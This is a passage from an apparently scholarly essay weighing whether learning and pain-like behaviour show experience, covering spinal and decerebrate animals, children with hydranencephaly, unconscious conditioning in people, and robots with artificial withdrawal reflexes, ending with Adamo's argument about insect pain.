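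The group also found two effects in spinal rats that psychologists usually explain by attention. In latent inhibition, an animal that has often encountered a signal on its own is slower to learn what the signal predicts. In overshadowing, an animal that encounters two signals together learns mostly about the more noticeable one. Anyone who takes either effect as a sign of conscious attention therefore needs a further reason to think that the animal isn't doing what the spinal cord does.

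There are human cases too. Ince, Brucker and Alba (1978) worked with a man whose spinal cord was completely severed and who could not control his bladder. They repeatedly paired a mild electrical stimulus on his thigh with a strong shock to the abdomen that made him urinate. Eventually the mild stimulus alone made him urinate, and the response did not fade over time. *Conditioned responding of the neurogenic bladder* (1978) describes a man injured at the neck, for whom the training worked only briefly. He applied the stimulus himself at home, but after several days it stopped working, and further training did not restore it properly. His limbs were weak but not completely paralysed, so his brain may still have had some contact with the cord below the injury. The first man is therefore the better evidence, though these are only two patients.

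If the man with the severed cord feels nothing in his thigh, then he can be conditioned without feeling the stimulus. As with Hunter's patient, this leaves open Lewes's question of whether the cord itself feels.

### Two classes of neurons in mice

Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, but another group has obtained similar learning in a different species. Aya Takeoka and colleagues published their study of mice in *Science* in 2024. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Takeoka works, the hind legs of two mice hung freely, and one mouse received electrical stimulation whenever its leg drooped too far. The other received the same stimulation at the same time regardless of its leg's position. After ten minutes, only the first mouse was keeping its leg up.

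A day later the researchers swapped the roles. The mice that had learned on the first day kept their legs up even though the stimulation no longer depended on leg position, so the cord had retained the earlier training. In another test the researchers repeated the original conditions, and trained mice reached the safe position faster than they had the day before.

To find the cells responsible, the group tested six lines of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Mice could not learn to keep the leg up without a class of neurons in the upper (dorsal) part of the cord that express the gene *Ptf1a*. Silencing these neurons on the second day, however, did not affect what the mice had already learned. Recall depended on neurons in the lower (ventral) part that express the gene *En1*. When the researchers silenced these on the second day, the mice behaved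 as if they had never been trained. Stimulating them instead made the leg reach the safe position 80 per cent faster.

Both classes are inhibitory, meaning they reduce the activity of other cells. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall* (Bichara, 2024) reports recordings from awake mice in which the *Ptf1a* neurons became more active during learning and stayed that way. These neurons seem to adjust signals from fibres that respond to harmful stimuli, so that the signals relevant to the task stand out. This agrees with Grau's view that much of the learning happens where sensory signals enter the cord. Researchers can now also switch off learning and recall separately to see what each depends on, which makes the case easier to assess.

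The role of the *En1* neurons may be compatible with Hoy's finding that a trained leg stays up without the cord. Hoy's group tested whether rats kept up a response they had just learned, while Takeoka's group tested whether mice could produce it again a day later. The muscle may sustain the posture at first, while the cord stores what is needed to return to it. No experiment described here has tested both in the same animals.

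RIKEN writes that the cord can associate "an unpleasant feeling with leg position". The researchers recorded how the legs moved and which neurons were active, but they didn't measure feelings. The mice would have done the same if the stimulation had felt like nothing.

*Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* reports that extensive practice at stepping after a complete cut can restore the lower cord's ability to produce weight-bearing walking. *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery* reports that in mice this recovery depends on yet another class of cells. Grau's group presumes that the practice revives a stepping circuit that existed before the injury, so this recovery is weaker evidence that a cord can learn something new.

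### Headless insects

Grau's hanging-leg apparatus is a variant of one that the zoologist Adrian Horridge used to train headless insects to hold up a leg to avoid shocks. Takeoka's group also drew on insect studies, according to *Wired to learn and remember* (2024) from VIB, a Belgian research institute that backs the laboratory where the group did the work.

Church and Lerner's objection applies to insects as much as to rats. If the only evidence of learning is that the master's leg touches the solution less often than the yoked one, legs that cannot learn would produce the same result. But if headless insects do learn, then learning to keep a leg away from a shock is weak evidence of pain even in an insect that still has its head. Clusters of nerve cells in an insect's body control its legs, and the insect may be using only those to learn.

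### Disputes over the word "learning"

For a long time, most learning theorists thought instrumental learning required a brain. Grau and colleagues blame terminology for part of the resistance to the idea that the spinal cord can learn this way. They suspect that few people would object to the claim that a particular leg angle can come to make the leg bend if shocks always begin at that angle. The same people object to the claim that the spinal cord is capable of "operant learning", because the term implies much more.

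Grau's group also argues that evolution prepares animals for much of what they learn, in reply to critics who say that "true" associative learning must create a new connection. Rats that become ill after tasting something and seeing a light learn to avoid the taste but not the light, while rats that are shocked instead learn to avoid the light but not the taste. Even pressing a bar for food, which looks arbitrary, builds on things that rats already tend to do.

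The critics still have a point about the mechanism. Pairing two stimuli could make an animal respond more to the first by keeping the response from weakening through habituation, by strengthening a response that was already there, or by creating a new connection. Grau's group agrees that experiments can tell these apart, for example by comparing the response to the trained signal with the response to an unfamiliar one. They deny that only creating a new connection deserves to be called learning. But if an animal forms new connections of a kind that no spinal cord has been shown to form, the cord is not a counterexample to the claim that this ability is evidence of experience.

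Confusingly, researchers also speak of "operant conditioning" of spinal reflexes in animals whose brains are intact. *Calpains at the Crossroads of Spinal Cord Physiology, Plasticity, and Pathology*, a 2025 review, describes how people and animals can learn over days or weeks to strengthen or weaken a reflex when rewarded for it. In these experiments the brain does the learning and changes the cord. Jonathan Wolpaw's group trained monkeys this way with fruit juice, and the altered reflex remained after the researchers cut the cord. Lotze similarly suggested that the cord of Pflüger's frog kept habits acquired while the head was still on. Habits acquired before the cut can't explain Grau's results, because his master and yoked rats had the same history until then and differed only in what happened afterwards.

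Grau's own reason for not calling the spinal rat's learning strictly operant is a distinction that the psychologist B. F. Skinner drew between responses that a stimulus elicits and actions that an animal produces on its own. The shock elicits the rat's bend, and Grau and colleagues expect that an experimenter could not replace the shock with just any other reward or punishment. In Skinner's terms, they write, the spinal rat's learning is "a form of respondent conditioning", a change in a reflex.

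## Animals without a forebrain and people who learn without awareness

A rat that has lost its forebrain but kept its brainstem can cry out, lick a wound and attack whatever hurts it, which is far more than a severed spinal cord can do. If such an animal feels nothing, these responses are weak evidence of pain, but some researchers think the upper brainstem can produce feeling on its own. Experiments on people avoid part of this uncertainty, because an experimenter can ask them what they noticed.

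### Decerebrate animals

To decerebrate a rodent, a surgeon removes the cerebral cortex, the grey matter beneath it, the hippocampus, the olfactory bulbs and the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. The midbrain, lower brainstem and cerebellum remain. Some surgeons also remove the superior colliculi, two swellings on the roof of the midbrain that help turn the eyes and head towards things. Researchers sometimes also use "decerebrate" for birds that lost only their cerebral hemispheres, or telencephalon, and kept the thalamus.

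Mason and Lavery quote Clifford Woolf's 1984 description of how decerebrate rats react to harmful stimuli. The rats pulled away, cried out, turned to the injured spot and licked or bit it, and tried to escape or attack. When the stimulus stopped, they went straight back to grooming or sitting passively. They did not keep licking the injury or lie still, as an intact rat would, and they did not avoid the experimenter afterwards.

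The injuries did cause long-term changes in the excitability of the reflex that pulls the leg away, which Woolf was studying. So the rats' nervous systems were still affected by the injury, although the rest of their behaviour showed no sign of it. Anyone who watched only the first few seconds would have had good reason to think that the rats were in pain.

Other decerebrate animals also seem to express emotions. Decerebrate chicks make what researchers call distress calls when cold and contentment calls when warm, and decerebrate rats swallow more sugar solution when hungry. Morphine weakens the reflex that pulls a decerebrate rat's tail away, but Matthies and Franklin reported in 1992 that it did not reduce such rats' reaction to formalin, an irritant.

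### What they can learn

Decerebrate cats can learn which of two tones predicts a shock. In 1977 Norman, Buchwald and Villablanca reported that the cats slowly learned to blink at one tone and not the other. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new pairing.

*Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning* explains why this is possible. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the shock or puff of air arrives, and a circuit through the brainstem and cerebellum is enough to link the two. Trace conditioning, in which a gap separates them, also requires parts of the forebrain, including the hippocampus, according to the same paper. But Kotani and colleagues reported in 2003 that decerebrate guinea pigs showed trace conditioning of the eyeblink, so the forebrain may be necessary only for some versions of the task. Mason and Lavery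 allow that learning how long the gap lasts may require awareness, even if learning across a gap does not.

Researchers also disagree about whether decerebrate rats can learn avoidance. A rat placed head-down on a slope usually turns to face uphill. Huston and colleagues (1985) shocked rats on the tail when they turned, and both normal and decerebrate rats learned to stop turning. But in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, Brian Key states that decerebrate rats fail to learn to avoid electric shock, and concludes that avoidance learning needs the cerebrum. He adds that intact rats escape from a cold surface at about 16°C, whereas brainstem reflexes such as paw licking start only below 5°C. The two claims may be about different abilities, since Huston's rats had to suppress a movement they already made, while Key means moving to a safe place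 or pressing a lever to end a shock.

The pigeon experiments came closer to operant learning. In Cerutti and Ferrari's *Operant discrimination learning in detelencephalated pigeons* (1995), ten birds lost most of the telencephalon before any training. The eleven control birds had either no operation or a sham one. Each hungry bird faced a key that lit up red and yellow in turn, and pecking it brought food under only one of the colours. The birds with lesions learned to respond differently to the two colours but needed more sessions than the controls.

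In *Operant Discriminative Learning and Evidence of Subtelencephalic Plastic Changes After Long-Term Detelencephalation*, Cerutti, Diaz-Cintra and colleagues (2003) also swapped the colours. The lesioned birds then scored about 0.50 on an index of discrimination, which suggests that they pecked about equally under both lights. So these birds failed at a reversal, while the decerebrate cats managed one with their eyeblinks. Whether an animal can change what it has learned in one kind of task is therefore little guide to whether it can do so in another.

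Both pigeon papers call this operant learning, but Mason and Lavery classify it as instrumental, because pigeons peck spontaneously and training only directs the pecking. Mason and Lavery also mention decerebrate duck embryos that learned to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, and say it is unclear whether the flexing was a new action or a modified reflex.

Rats without a telencephalon failed a harder task. In *Swimming escape learning in rats with telencephalic lesions* (Tomaz, Okada and colleagues, 1989), rats could escape from a tank of water by climbing onto a platform. Rats that had lost the cortex on one or both sides learned to do this, as did rats that had lost one whole hemisphere, but rats that had lost both hemispheres did not. Since the rats without any cortex succeeded, the important tissue must lie deeper in the hemispheres. The result fits the idea that learning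 a new action requires something the brainstem lacks. It is less clear that this is feeling, since the deeper parts of the hemispheres also help to select and organise movements.

### The case for feeling in the brainstem

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker rejects the view that consciousness depends on the cortex, which is the usual reason for assuming that these animals feel nothing. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argues that a system in the upper brainstem, running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon, can support a basic form of consciousness by itself.

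Merker starts from the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, talking with their patients throughout. In 1954 they summarised 750 such operations. They were impressed that removing a large piece of cortex deprived the patient of particular abilities but never interrupted consciousness. An absence seizure, by contrast, can consist of little more than a lapse of consciousness. The patient stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on. Penfield and Jasper could never produce the full electrical pattern of such a seizure by stimulating the cortex, and suspected that the seizures started deeper in the brain.

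According to Merker, consciousness helps an animal decide what to do next. This requires the brain to combine information about where things are, which movements are possible and what the body needs, and he thinks the structures around the superior colliculi bring these together. He gives the example of breathing, which people don't notice while their blood gases are normal. When the airway is blocked, they feel panic, because they now have to act on their surroundings. His account makes sense of why suffocation feels so urgent, but it doesn't show that combining the same information in a brainstem without a cortex would feel like anything.

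The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp also argued that basic emotions arise below the cortex, partly because stimulating circuits there works as a reward or punishment. He and others reported that rats without a cortex still play.

After recovering from surgery, decorticate rats play, climb, swim, groom, mate and defend themselves, and a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. Females that lose their cortex soon after birth can raise pups. Decorticate rats do as well as intact ones on several learning tests. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can learn to use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

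Standard decerebration removes the diencephalon and sometimes the superior colliculi, so Woolf's rats lacked part of the system that Merker thinks produces consciousness. Someone who accepts his theory could still agree that the rats felt nothing. The pigeons kept most of this system, though Cerutti and colleagues later found damage in it, including disordered layers in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus. If Merker is right, the pigeons may have felt hunger and the pleasure of food, so they would not be a clear case of learning without experience.

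### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, often by a stroke, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have commonly classed children with the condition as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of these children at home in the 1990s and judged all four conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

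Merker joined an internet support group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of its messages and spent a week with five of the families at Disney World. He saw children smile and laugh in response to people they knew, and cry or arch their backs when displeased. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or switched on favourite toys.

*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) then surveyed 108 caregivers, about 90 of whom answered each question. Of those who answered, 96 per cent said that their child felt pain, 91 per cent that the child knew the immediate family, and 89 per cent that the child smiled. Only 31 per cent said that the child could activate switches purposefully.

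Parents may well overestimate what their children can do. Aleman and Merker reply that 91 per cent of the caregivers said they had never seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt, although they could easily have said they had. This makes general exaggeration less likely. But when the caregivers explained how they knew the child was in pain, most mentioned crying. Decerebrate rats cry out too, so a parent who reports the crying accurately may still be wrong about the pain.

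The pattern of damage suggests that the children's abilities don't come from the cortex that many of them still have. The visual cortex at the back of the brain often partly survives, while the auditory cortex almost never does, yet 93 per cent of caregivers said their child could hear and only 31 per cent gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the child could see. Intact hearing pathways in the brainstem explain this better than surviving cortex does. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who smiled although she had no neural tissue above the thalamus.

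Merker also argues from absence seizures. In the survey, 60 per cent of caregivers said that their child sometimes drifted into absences, and most of those who described the episodes found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker conclude that the child must be returning to consciousness. But the caregivers observed the return of movement and responsiveness, and the dispute is about whether these come with experience in a child without a cortex.

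A post on the Brains blog, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, accepts that these children wake, respond and express preferences, but says it is hard to tell whether they have subjective experience. It suggests checking whether their sleep has phases resembling REM and non-REM sleep, which differ in how often people report dreams. But this test assumes that the phases mean the same thing in a brain without a cortex.

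Some adults who lose much of the cortex on both sides become vegetative, which seems to count against Merker's view. He answers that such damage also disrupts brainstem systems that have depended on signals from the cortex all the person's life, whereas the brainstem of a child born without a cortex never had those signals. This explanation is plausible, and the children's behaviour makes it unsafe to assume that they feel nothing.

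Learning doesn't help to decide whether an infant without cerebral hemispheres is conscious. *Associative learning in premature hydranencephalic and normal twins* (1980) describes such an infant and her normal twin. Researchers repeatedly gave each of them two stimuli in succession and then left out the second. Both infants' heart rates changed at the omission, so both had learned to expect the second stimulus. If the first twin felt nothing, this shows that such learning doesn't require feeling, but the result is also compatible with her having been conscious like her twin.

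### Seeing without knowing it

Conscious adults can describe what they noticed. People with blindsight cannot see part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex. If an experimenter shows them something there and insists on a guess, they often guess correctly which way an object moved, which of two objects was larger, or even what expression a face had. They also avoid obstacles they say they cannot see, but fail if they have to act from memory a couple of seconds later.

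Masking produces something similar in people with normal vision. The experimenter flashes an image very briefly, just before or after other images that prevent the viewer from seeing it. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* describes an experiment by Dehaene and colleagues in which strings of random letters hid a number word. Participants then saw a visible number and judged whether it was larger or smaller than five. The hidden word still influenced their responses.

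Whether someone counts as unaware depends on the criterion. Under a subjective criterion, people are unaware of an image if they say they saw nothing. Under an objective criterion, they must also guess no better than chance what the image was. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* points out that researchers have not agreed on which to use. The subjective criterion may count a faint, uncertain glimpse as no experience. The objective one would class most people with blindsight as aware, because they guess well even though they insist that they see nothing.

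### Conditioning to an unseen image

Esteves and colleagues reported in 1994 that people could learn to fear faces they did not consciously see. After a masked angry or otherwise threatening face had repeatedly preceded a shock, the face made them sweat slightly, as measured by how well their skin conducted electricity. Hamm and colleagues reported in 2003 that a man blinded by cortical damage also learned to fear a visual cue. Greenwald and De Houwer (2017) had people quickly sort words into categories, such as male and female names. Participants became more accurate when a particular hidden image reliably preceded each category.

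In the shock experiments, the participants felt the shock but were unaware of the image. If the results are sound, they show that people can learn about a signal without experiencing it, but not that the punishment could have worked without hurting. They are therefore much better evidence about visual awareness than about pain.

The evidence that the images were really unseen is also disputed. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a 2025 reanalysis of 16 brain-imaging studies, identifies a common statistical mistake. Researchers find that people's guesses about an image are not significantly better than chance, but that the image significantly affects their brain activity or behaviour. They then conclude that the effect was unconscious, without testing whether the brain activity or behaviour was more sensitive to the image than the guesses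 were.

For example, suppose someone's true rate of correct guesses is 54 per cent. Over 100 guesses, that is less than one standard error above chance, and a researcher would call the person unaware. Over 2,500 guesses, it is four standard errors above chance. If the awareness test is short and the other test is long, a researcher can miss slight awareness.

Newer studies try to avoid this problem. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026) tested six people over many sessions, after training them thoroughly in the awareness task, and directly compared their awareness of hidden arrows with the arrows' effect on how quickly they responded to later ones. In three of the six, the effect was larger than awareness could explain, provided that the awareness test was at least as sensitive as the response-time test. The studies in *Remaking "The Unconscious"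 Paradigm, Act I* (2026), however, found bodily and behavioural responses to suppressed images only on trials in which participants had consciously perceived something. Unconscious effects of hidden images may therefore be real but weaker and less common than the older literature suggests.

### Not noticing the connection

People can also see both stimuli clearly without realising that one predicts the other. Researchers call this realisation contingency awareness, and *In the Blink of an Eye* describes a long dispute about whether conditioning requires it. Clark and Squire held that trace conditioning of the eyeblink does but delay conditioning does not. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks argued that nobody had convincingly shown either kind without awareness.

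*Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) repeated an earlier experiment that had reported conditioning in people who were unaware of what predicted the shock. It used two stimuli that were hard to tell apart, only one of which predicted a shock. Skin conductance showed conditioning in the 16 participants who worked out the connection but not in the other 18. The startle reflex, a blink at a sudden noise that becomes stronger when someone is afraid, showed conditioning without awareness. So whether conditioning seemed to require awareness depended on which response the researchers measured, even in the same people.

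The most recent large test was also negative. For *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and recorded participants' electrical brain activity. Participants felt a vibration while seeing a word, and the word's category helped to predict whether a loud noise or a neutral sound would follow. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had noticed the connection and 31 had not. The researchers found no sign of fear conditioning in the 31.

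*Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025) reported a different result. Participants the researchers classed as unaware still responded differently to the dangerous and safe cues, though less so than aware participants. They may have learned without awareness, or they may have known more than they put into words.

Even if only aware people learn, awareness may not be what makes the learning possible. People might notice a connection because they have already begun to react to it. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated lists, therefore sets two conditions for concluding that awareness is necessary. People who remain unaware must show no learning, and those who become aware must do so before they improve. An interview at the end of the experiment can establish only the first condition, because it can't show when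 people became aware.

The strongest evidence for learning without awareness comes from delay conditioning of simple reflexes. The brainstem and cerebellum can produce this learning in animals, and the startle results in people fit this. Researchers dispute whether people can acquire conditioned fear without noticing the connection between the stimuli, and the evidence against it is strongest for skin conductance and brain activity. They also still disagree about whether trace conditioning requires awareness, although experiments with hidden stimuli have reported trace conditioning without it.

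### Sleepers and unresponsive patients

Sleeping people can learn too. Ikeda and Morotomi conditioned people during non-REM sleep and reported in 1996 that the response carried over into wakefulness. In 2012, Arzi and colleagues reported trace conditioning in sleepers. These sleepers may have had dreams that they later forgot, but they had at least lost their ordinary awareness of the room, not just of one image or one connection.

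The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tried conditioning on patients with severe brain injuries who could not communicate. They sounded a tone and, after a gap, blew a puff of air at the patient's eye. Some patients began to tense the muscles around the eye before the puff. In *Can unresponsive brains learn*, an article in The Scientist, the brain-injury specialist Joseph Giacino, who was not involved, called this strong evidence of an active and selective learning process. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn, so some of the patients may have been partly conscious.

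A later study makes this more plausible. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* tested 353 adults with brain injuries by asking them to carry out mental tasks while researchers recorded their brain activity. Of the 241 who made no visible response to commands, 60 showed brain activity indicating that they were following the instructions. The method detected this activity in only 43 of the 112 who visibly responded, so it misses many people who can follow commands. Unresponsive patients who show trace conditioning are therefore among the weakest counterexamples to the claim that such conditioning requires consciousness.

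### Learning what to do

*Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione et al., 2008) reported that people could learn when to act from symbols they could not see. A masked symbol appeared, and participants chose whether to press a button. Pressing tended to win money after some symbols and lose it after others. Participants gradually pressed more often after the winning symbols.

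*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) found the same effect in two experiments, but only when participants were attending to the place where the hidden symbol appeared. However, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora and colleagues, 2022) again found no learning from unseen symbols, as in the team's earlier study. When participants could see the symbols, their hearts slowed after a wrong choice but not after a right one, and when they could not, their hearts reacted the same way to both. Skora and colleagues suggest that people may need consciousness to adapt their behaviour when they have to select an action.

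Another explanation is that masking leaves the brain with too faint a signal from a symbol to link it to a win or a loss. This could happen whether or not awareness has any function. The failures show that learning to choose is harder with hidden cues, but they don't establish that it is harder because people don't consciously experience the cues.

Even the positive results would not be operant learning in the strict sense. The participants had instructions, knew that pressing the button might win them money, and got feedback on their winnings. Mason and Lavery note that nobody knows whether the participants could have learned to press the button at all from hidden rewards alone.

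The strongest hints that a reward or punishment can work unnoticed come from two experiments. In one, participants controlled the temperature of a device touching their hand and thought their task was to keep it steady. The researchers were using small changes in heat to train them, for example to tolerate higher and higher temperatures. Participants learned whether or not they could say what had been reinforcing them. In the other, former opioid users pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling no effect. They had instructions about the lever, so the morphine kept them pressing it but did not teach them to press it.

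## Robots that behave as if in pain

Some robots pull away from harmful contact, limp when damaged or learn to avoid whatever hit them, and hardly anyone believes they feel pain. They seem to be clearer cases of pain-like behaviour without experience than decerebrate rats, but the reasons for thinking they feel nothing need as much checking as the behaviour does.

### Tortoises and damaged walkers

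The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built some of the first such machines in Bristol in the late 1940s. His "tortoises" were three-wheeled robots with a light sensor, a touch switch under the shell, two motors and two vacuum tubes. A tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from very bright light. When its shell hit something, the switch changed the circuit so that the robot ignored light and pushed and turned until it was free. When its battery ran low, bright light stopped repelling it, and it drove into a lit hutch to recharge. Walter later produced Pavlovian conditioning with a circuit made of a few electronic components. The circuit could link a whistle to a knock on the shell, so that the whistle alone set off the avoiding movements.

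*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that learns to walk again after losing a leg. Before the robot walks, a computer simulates millions of gaits and sorts them by the fraction of time each leg touches the ground. This fraction can take five values for each of the six legs, which gives 15,625 combinations, and the computer looks for the fastest gait for each combination. The resulting map holds about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

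When the robot detects that it has slowed down, its program picks a gait from the map, favouring those whose predicted speed is high or very uncertain. The robot tries the gait and measures its speed with a camera. The program then corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so one failure with a gait that relies on a broken leg lowers the predicted speed of many others that rely on that leg. The search stops when a gait reaches more than 90 per cent of the best speed that the map still predicts. For example, if that speed is 0.23 metres per second, a gait that reaches 0.21 is good enough.

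The researchers shortened one leg by half, cut the power to a leg, removed a leg, or removed two. A standard gait that moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second moved the damaged robot at about 0.04. After a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, the robot had found gaits with typical speeds between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the damage.

When Cully and colleagues' robot lost a middle leg, the gaits that still worked included those that used that leg least. A dog walking this way would seem to be favouring a sore leg, and the researchers compare their method with the way an injured animal learns which limp hurts least. But the robot doesn't diagnose its injury, and it searches for a new gait by measuring only how fast it walks. It has nothing that detects harm, so it can limp without even nociception.

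A robot can also recover without trial and error. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, Farghdani and Chhabra (2025) give a program a list of the legs that still work. It chooses a stepping order that keeps at least three feet on the ground, then simulates different foot placements and selects one that takes the robot far forward with little turning or drifting. The robot walks again within an hour without learning from the consequences of its own steps. Someone who saw the two robots only before and after their recovery could not tell which had learned.

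### Artificial pain reflexes

Other engineers build the detection of harm into the robot. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads that measure pressure. Their program converts the change in pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is 0 below 6 hectopascals, and the arm does not react to the touch. The gain rises to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and to 1 at 20. The value of 0.35 comes from an experiment in which people's arms moved about a third as far after a moderately painful stimulus as after a strong one.

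In one version of the reflex, the program calculates how far to turn each joint:

movement = pain gain × weight of the joint × maximum movement of the joint

Each joint's weight depends on where the arm is touched. For example, a push of 9 hectopascals on the forearm gives a gain of 0.175. The elbow has a weight of 0.8 for this contact and a maximum movement of 146 degrees, so it bends by about 20 degrees. The arm then returns to its earlier position and resumes its task, much as Woolf's decerebrate rats went straight back to grooming.

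The group also built a version that makes the same movement wherever it is touched, and another that moves the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people tried all three versions. They rated the fixed movement as the most natural and the most human-like, while the version modelled on human reflexes did not come first on any measure. This is a modest result from few participants, but it suggests that how human a robot seems to an observer is weak evidence of whether it works like a human.

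In some robots the skin itself triggers the reflex. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin that reacts to intense or persistent pressure without central processing. According to Mint's *Robots that feel pain?*, signals from a gentle touch go to the robot's main processor, but pressure above a set threshold sends a high-voltage pulse straight to the motors. A similar shortcut through the spinal cord pulls a hand off a hot stove. Each working sensor also sends a regular signal, so the robot can locate a cut in the skin from the missing signals. TechSpot reports that in tests an arm with this skin recoiled from excessive pressure, and a robotic face connected to it changed its expression.

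The TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Neuromorphic tactile intelligence in robotics and prosthetics* describes a humanoid robot that makes graded withdrawal movements in response to harmful heat. Łysoń's *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (November 2026) describes a robotic hand from China that pulls back from a needle and has skin sensitive enough to let it pick up a pencil lead half a millimetre thick.

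Press reports often say that such robots feel pain, but the engineers are usually more careful. Babayeva and colleagues call their subject "artificial nociception" and distinguish it from subjective pain. In the University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, a developer explains that "pain" is only shorthand for learning from an external stimulus. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* says that robots can't feel pain, but also says that the Hong Kong skin can make a robot "feel aware of what pain would feel like".

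### How the robots do on tests for animal pain

Researchers who study pain in animals look not only for withdrawal but also for behaviours such as guarding a wound or limping, learning to avoid places where harm occurred, and weighing harm avoidance against other needs (Sharkey, 2024, *Could a robot feel pain?*). Robots can do versions of all of these.

As an example of learned avoidance, Sharkey describes an experiment by Feng and Zeng with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A black object hit the robot's arm and knocked it out of its expected position, which activated a "pain" module in an artificial neural network. A camera recorded the object, and the network learned to associate the sight of it with the blow. When the object appeared again, the robot moved out of the way.

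In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, the biologist Shelley Adamo (2019) describes a study by Parisi and Petrosino in which robots faced a trade-off between finding food and surviving an artificial predator. They normally accepted low-quality food, but took only the best when there were signs of the predator. Shaken honeybees similarly become more likely to reject an ambiguous stimulus, which some researchers have interpreted as an emotional response. Adamo also describes a robotic rat with a programmed "discomfort" at being wet. It learns to solve a water maze, a standard test for laboratory rats, and its only reward is that the discomfort stops.

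None of these robots does everything on the list. They show that each ability can occur without the others, but leave open whether a robot with all of them would need a different kind of control system. Robots also fail the criteria that involve a brain or the effects of painkillers. An engineer could imitate a painkiller by lowering the arm's pain gain, which would make the arm withdraw less, but this would not be further evidence that it had been in pain.

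### Adamo's argument about insects

Adamo uses the robots to argue that insects probably don't feel pain. Part of the argument is that robots can respond to harm in flexible, motivated ways without experiencing anything, so the same responses in an insect don't establish that it feels anything. Adamo has applied the same reasoning to fish.

The second part is about evolution. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, and a fruit fly has only about 100,000 neurons in its brain. Adamo calculates that if feeling pain took 100 more, the brain would need 0.1 per cent more energy, probably leaving less for something else, such as reproduction. One extra neuron adds proportionally about a million times more to the energy needs of a fruit fly's brain than to those of a person's. The long connections that seem to support pain in people would use still more energy. An insect could save energy by using the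 same neurons for several purposes, but in computer models, networks with too many tasks eventually perform worse at them. If simple circuits can produce the same behaviour without experience, evolution should favour those circuits.

The first part of Adamo's argument shows only that insects might not feel pain. A pocket calculator can multiply without understanding numbers, but a child who multiplies may still understand them. Similarly, a robot can avoid harm without feeling anything, but an insect may do it in a different way. To conclude that insects probably don't feel pain, Adamo needs the argument about evolution.

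That argument assumes that the robot's way would also take fewer resources than feeling pain in an insect. Some of the robots have very simple circuits, but the six-legged walker of Cully and colleagues needs a store of 13,000 gaits and millions of simulations to fill it. Nobody has shown that an insect could do the same with fewer neurons than it would need to feel pain. Evolution also has to work with the nervous systems that an animal's ancestors had, while an engineer can design a new one.

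Another assumption is that experience needs neurons of its own. It may instead come with processing that the insect needs anyway, such as combining information about its body and surroundings, in which case an insect without experience would save no resources. Adamo replies that even shared neurons use resources, and that insects seem to lack the extensive connections between brain regions that human pain depends on. This lack of connections is a serious reason to doubt that insects feel pain, but it comes from the study of brains and does not depend on evidence from robots.

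The argument also has trouble explaining why people feel pain. If robots show that pain adds nothing useful to behaviour, then human pain is a burden with no benefit, and evolution should have removed it too. If pain does help people in some way that the robots don't reproduce, it might also help an insect. Adamo could answer that the benefit depends on abilities that insects have less of, and that each neuron is a smaller burden for a large brain than for a small one. That is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on what pain is for, which the robots don't establish.

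Adamo (2016) made an earlier version of the argument in *Do insects feel pain?*, concluding that robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. Robert Elwood, who studies pain in crabs and other crustaceans, replied in *Might insects experience pain?* (2016) that robots do so because engineers design them to. A robot that trains dentists reacts to clumsy treatment because someone wanted it to look like a patient in pain. Insects have no designer, and Elwood could not see what they would gain by acting as if they were in pain when they weren't.

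This objection works well against using the dental robot as evidence, but less well against the walker. No engineer programmed the walker's limp or wanted the robot to look hurt. The program found the limp because it was the fastest way to walk. An insect that protects an injured leg could benefit in the same way, with or without pain, and would not be imitating anything.

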